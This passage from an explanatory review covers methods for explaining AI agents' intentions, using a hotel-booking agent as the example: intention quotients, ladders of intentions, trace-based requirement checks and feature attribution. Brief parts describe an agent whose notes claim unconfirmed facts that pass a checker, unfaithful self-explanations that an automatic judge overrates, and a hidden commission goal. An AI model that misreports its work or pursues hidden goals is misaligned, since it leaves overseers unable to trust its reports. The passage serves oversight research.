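The quotient shows how close the agent comes to doing all it could to bring about the outcome, and the scope shows how much its choices matter. The table shows both, calculated from invented figures for the hotel agent's chance of ending up with a refundable room.

| Situation | Agent's chance | Highest | Lowest | Quotient | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
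| An ordinary website | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Refundable rooms usually sell out before the agent can pay | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| A promotion adds free cancellation to nine in ten non-refundable rooms | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Potential intention is enough to clear up the case where rooms sell out, since 0.38 is almost the most the agent could achieve. During the promotion, an agent that always chose non-refundable rooms would have reached 0.90, only slightly below the agent's 0.92. A developer who compared 0.92 only with the maximum of 1 would miss this and might conclude that the agent was trying hard to keep the dates open.

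Cano Córdoba and colleagues designed their measures to help investigators distinguish intended harm from negligence and accidents. In their simulated example, a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck has blocked its view. The car's quotient was 0.73, just below the 0.75 required as evidence of intention, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, meaning it could have done little to change the outcome. The evidence was therefore insufficient.

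The researchers then varied the slipperiness of the road, the pedestrian's caution and the presence of the truck. Across 21 scenarios, including the original, the average quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope to 0.50, which they took as evidence of an intention to hit the pedestrian. The result for a second driving program was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios, with a quotient of 0.53. A third scored 0.14, which counted as evidence against intention. Most of the difference between the three programs emerged in the extra scenarios, since all three had looked much the same in the original accident.

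A high quotient doesn't establish a reason, because the method can't show what the agent believed. A car that misidentified the pedestrian as a shadow might drive on just as a malicious one would. Cano Córdoba and colleagues accept this and claim only that the method provides incomplete evidence of intention. The method also requires an accurate model of the relevant environment, which may be feasible for a crossing but is hard to imagine for the open web.

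### From the action up to the designer

A user who learns that the hotel agent opened the terms in order to book a refundable room may then ask why it wanted one. Montese describes the ladder of intentions, a framework for such follow-up questions. The agent's executed action is at the bottom, its designer's intentions are at the top, and each level contains the causes of the level below.

| Level | Why-question | Possible answer for the hotel agent |
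| --- | --- | --- |
| Executed action | Why did the agent choose this action, and why did it believe the action fitted its policy? | It opened the terms because it checks them before booking, and it believed the link led to them. |
| Policy, or way of choosing actions | Why did it follow this policy, and why did it believe the policy would fulfil its desires? | It checks terms because it wants a room the user can cancel, and it believed that the terms would settle this. |
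| Intention | Why did it form this intention, and why did it believe the intention suited its priorities? | It puts flexibility ahead of price, and it believed the dates might move. |
| Designer's intentions | Why does the agent have these priorities? | Its developer wanted it to be careful with other people's money. |

*Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024), an earlier outline, gives examples from the cooking game. "What do you intend to do?" and "How do you plan to deliver soup?" are questions about planning. "Why did you prioritise delivering soup over putting an onion in the pot?" concerns how the agent weighs its desires. Gimenez-Abalos connects such higher questions with Malle's causal histories. This seems clearly right for the designer's intentions, but less so for the agent's priorities, because those are valuings if the agent weighs them while choosing.

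Policy graphs can answer questions about actions and policies, while Montese is still working on questions about priorities. In Montese's example, a self-driving car is about to change lanes but brakes hard when another car cuts in. A policy graph can support the answer that the self-driving car stopped to avoid a collision. But the car had also intended to change lanes, and a full explanation would say that it put safety first when the two aims conflicted. According to Montese, existing methods assume that an agent pursues only one goal at a time, or only the most likely of several.

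Records of an agent's behaviour are unlikely to show what its developer intended. They may show that the hotel agent regularly pays more for flexibility, but not whether its developer meant it to or failed to notice. To assign responsibility, an auditor would need design documents, training records or the developer's testimony.

### Checking each requirement against the trace

Policy graphs require many similar runs, whereas the user of a language-model agent usually has one surprising run to explain. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, propose a framework for explaining a single run from its execution trace. It has four main stages:

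1. Put the trace into a standard form that separates what the agent wrote from what its tools returned.
2. Split the user's request into requirements that someone could check one at a time.
3. At each step, record whether the agent acts as if each requirement has been met, and whether the trace supports this.
4. Write the explanation from these records.

The agent's next action shows whether it treats a requirement as met. The evidence can be internal, such as the agent's notes and the inputs it gives its tools, or external, such as a web page that a tool returns. A language model proposes the entries and must cite the part of the trace that supports each one. Ordinary code then rejects citations to parts of the trace that don't exist or are the wrong kind, and labels each combination of entries.

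Four of the eight labels describe agreement between the agent's behaviour and the evidence. Three of these cover requirements that the agent treats as met and that internal evidence, external evidence or both support. The fourth, a "genuine gap", covers requirements that the agent treats as unmet and that nothing in the trace supports. The other four labels are mismatches. The table applies them to the requirement that the Lisbon room can be cancelled free of charge.

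| Label | Does the agent act as if the requirement is met? | Evidence in the trace | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ungrounded | Yes | None | It pays for a room without any sign that cancellation is free. |
| Missed internal evidence | No | Internal only | Its notes record free cancellation, but it goes on looking for the terms. |
| Missed external evidence | No | External only | The page states that cancellation is free, but it goes on looking. |
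| Missed recognition | No | Both | The page and its notes both state this, but it goes on looking. |

Suppose the agent sees a 170-euro room advertised as "flexible" and pays for it at once. The word could refer to check-in times, and neither the pages it saw nor its notes mention free cancellation. The payment shows that the agent is treating the free-cancellation requirement as met, so the framework labels the requirement ungrounded. The explanation might read, "The agent paid for the room as if cancellation were free, but found nothing to confirm this." If the user had asked the agent instead, it might have replied, "I chose a room you could cancel without losing money." That may be an honest report of its goal, but it would hide the fact that the user still needs to check whether cancellation is free.

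The framework can still miss errors. If the agent had written "free cancellation confirmed" in its notes without having read it anywhere, the note could count as internal evidence, and the label would be "self grounded", which Vineis and colleagues class as agreement. A cautious overseer should therefore treat requirements supported only by the agent's own notes as unconfirmed. The results also depend on the list of requirements. The user wrote only "provisional dates", so a model that didn't take this as a request for free cancellation would not check for it.

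### How well the explanations match the trace

Vineis and colleagues applied their framework to 548 traces of agents that used tools such as web search and a calculator to answer questions. For 32 of these traces, covering 12 questions, human annotators built step-by-step reference reports. A generated report's score was the share of requirements it represented correctly, with any discrepancy counted as an error. The framework's reports averaged 0.816. When the researchers asked the same language model to complete the whole report in one go, using the same format, its reports averaged 0.061, and 74% of them scored zero.

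The score is so low partly because one wrong piece of supporting evidence made an entry count as wrong. The reference also used the framework's own categories. Even so, a gap this large suggests that checking the entries step by step made the reports much more accurate.

People also rated the finished explanations. The table compares the full framework with a language model that simply read the trace and explained it.

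| Human judgement | Full framework | Direct explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good overall | 97% | 31% |
| Unfaithful to the trace | 0% | 46% |
| Covers the essential information | 94% | 73% |

The direct explanations did worst on faithfulness, but most seemed reasonably complete, so a user without the trace would have had little reason to doubt them. The 31% figure covers 26 explanations. It drops to 22% in a separate analysis of the 23 that an automatic judge, another language model, had also rated. The judge rated 83% of those 23 as good. A company that relied on such a judge to check its agent's explanations could badly overestimate how good they are.

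The researchers also had the framework's narrator write explanations from the reports the model had completed in one go. People rated only 55% of these as good overall, but found them almost as well written as the framework's own (87% against 94%). The framework's advantage therefore came mainly from the checked contents rather than the style.

The human evaluation covered only 12 questions, and every system used the same lightweight model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A stronger model might explain a trace much better without help. All the tasks were questions, which are easier to split into requirements than a request to plan a pleasant holiday. The ratings also don't show whether the explanations help users catch or correct mistakes. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies also had checklists of requirements, which made them faster but hardly more accurate.

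### Why one step is often too little

Feature-based explanations also rely on something measurable, the influence of each input on an output. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) ask whether such explanations remain useful when a system acts over many steps. They first trained two programs to sort job advertisements into IT and other work, then made small changes to the input and measured how consistently the explanations ranked the most influential words. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the explanations scored 0.86 for a simple statistical program and 0.61 for a small neural network. These scores measure stability, and a stable explanation can still misidentify which words influenced the output.

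They then examined agents doing 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web research tasks. Another language model, GPT-5, read each trace without knowing whether the agent had succeeded, and marked six kinds of problem. In the airline tasks, the clearest sign of failure was losing track of the state of the task, for example by relying on an outdated constraint. This problem appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of the runs with this problem and 73.5% of those without it.

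These percentages imply 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper elsewhere reports 28 and 22, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Only two runs succeeded in the web tasks, so those tasks provide little evidence about what separates success from failure. Not every problem causes a run to fail. In the airline tasks, incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), perhaps because agents that attempt more complicated steps make more mistakes they can recover from.

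Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that feature attribution can't reliably diagnose an agent's failures, but their experiment tested this only indirectly. They trained a second program to predict success from the six kinds of problem, then calculated how much each kind influenced that program's predictions. They didn't measure which of the agent's own inputs influenced its actions. Their method showed which problems mattered across all the runs, but it could hardly have shown where a particular run went wrong.

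The general argument is stronger than the experiment. If the hotel agent enters the wrong week in its first search, every later step may still be sensible given the page the agent sees. A heat map of the final payment might correctly highlight the price and the cancellation terms without revealing that the week is wrong. An explanation of the first search could reveal the error, but the user would have to know to ask about that step. With a trace, the user can follow the wrong date back to the step where it first appeared.

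### What a trace leaves out

A trace records what an agent saw and did, but not the computation that led from one to the other. Suppose two hotel-booking agents both search for rooms, open the terms of the first room on the list, find that cancellation is free, and pay. The first agent would have moved on if the room had been non-refundable, while the second always opens the terms but books the first room regardless. Their traces are identical, so the framework of Vineis and colleagues would give both the same labels and the same explanation. That explanation could describe both agents' actions accurately, but its suggestion that free cancellation mattered to the choice would be true only of the first agent.

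The agent's written reasoning, which the trace often includes, may not fill this gap because it is a self-report and may leave out what actually influenced the model. Logs can also be incomplete, and later analysis cannot recover what the software never recorded.

More runs would help a policy graph separate the two agents, as long as the first room was sometimes non-refundable. They wouldn't help when two possible goals always go together. If every refundable room on the website also pays a higher commission, the same actions fulfil both a desire to protect the user and a desire to earn commission. Both desires then have an intention of 0.54 in the four-state example, and the user will hear about whichever one the developer thought to propose.

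Gimenez-Abalos suggests testing a policy graph as a whole by building a stand-in agent that acts on the graph's probabilities. If the stand-in performs as well as the original, the argument goes, the graph must capture the same processes. Equal performance is good evidence that the graph includes the facts needed to do the task, but it doesn't show that the two agents work in the same way. A stand-in could copy the hotel agent's bookings perfectly without containing any wish to protect the user or to earn commission.

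The developer has to put the two goals in conflict to tell them apart, as Højmark and colleagues did by setting the grader's preferences against those of OpenAI's leadership.
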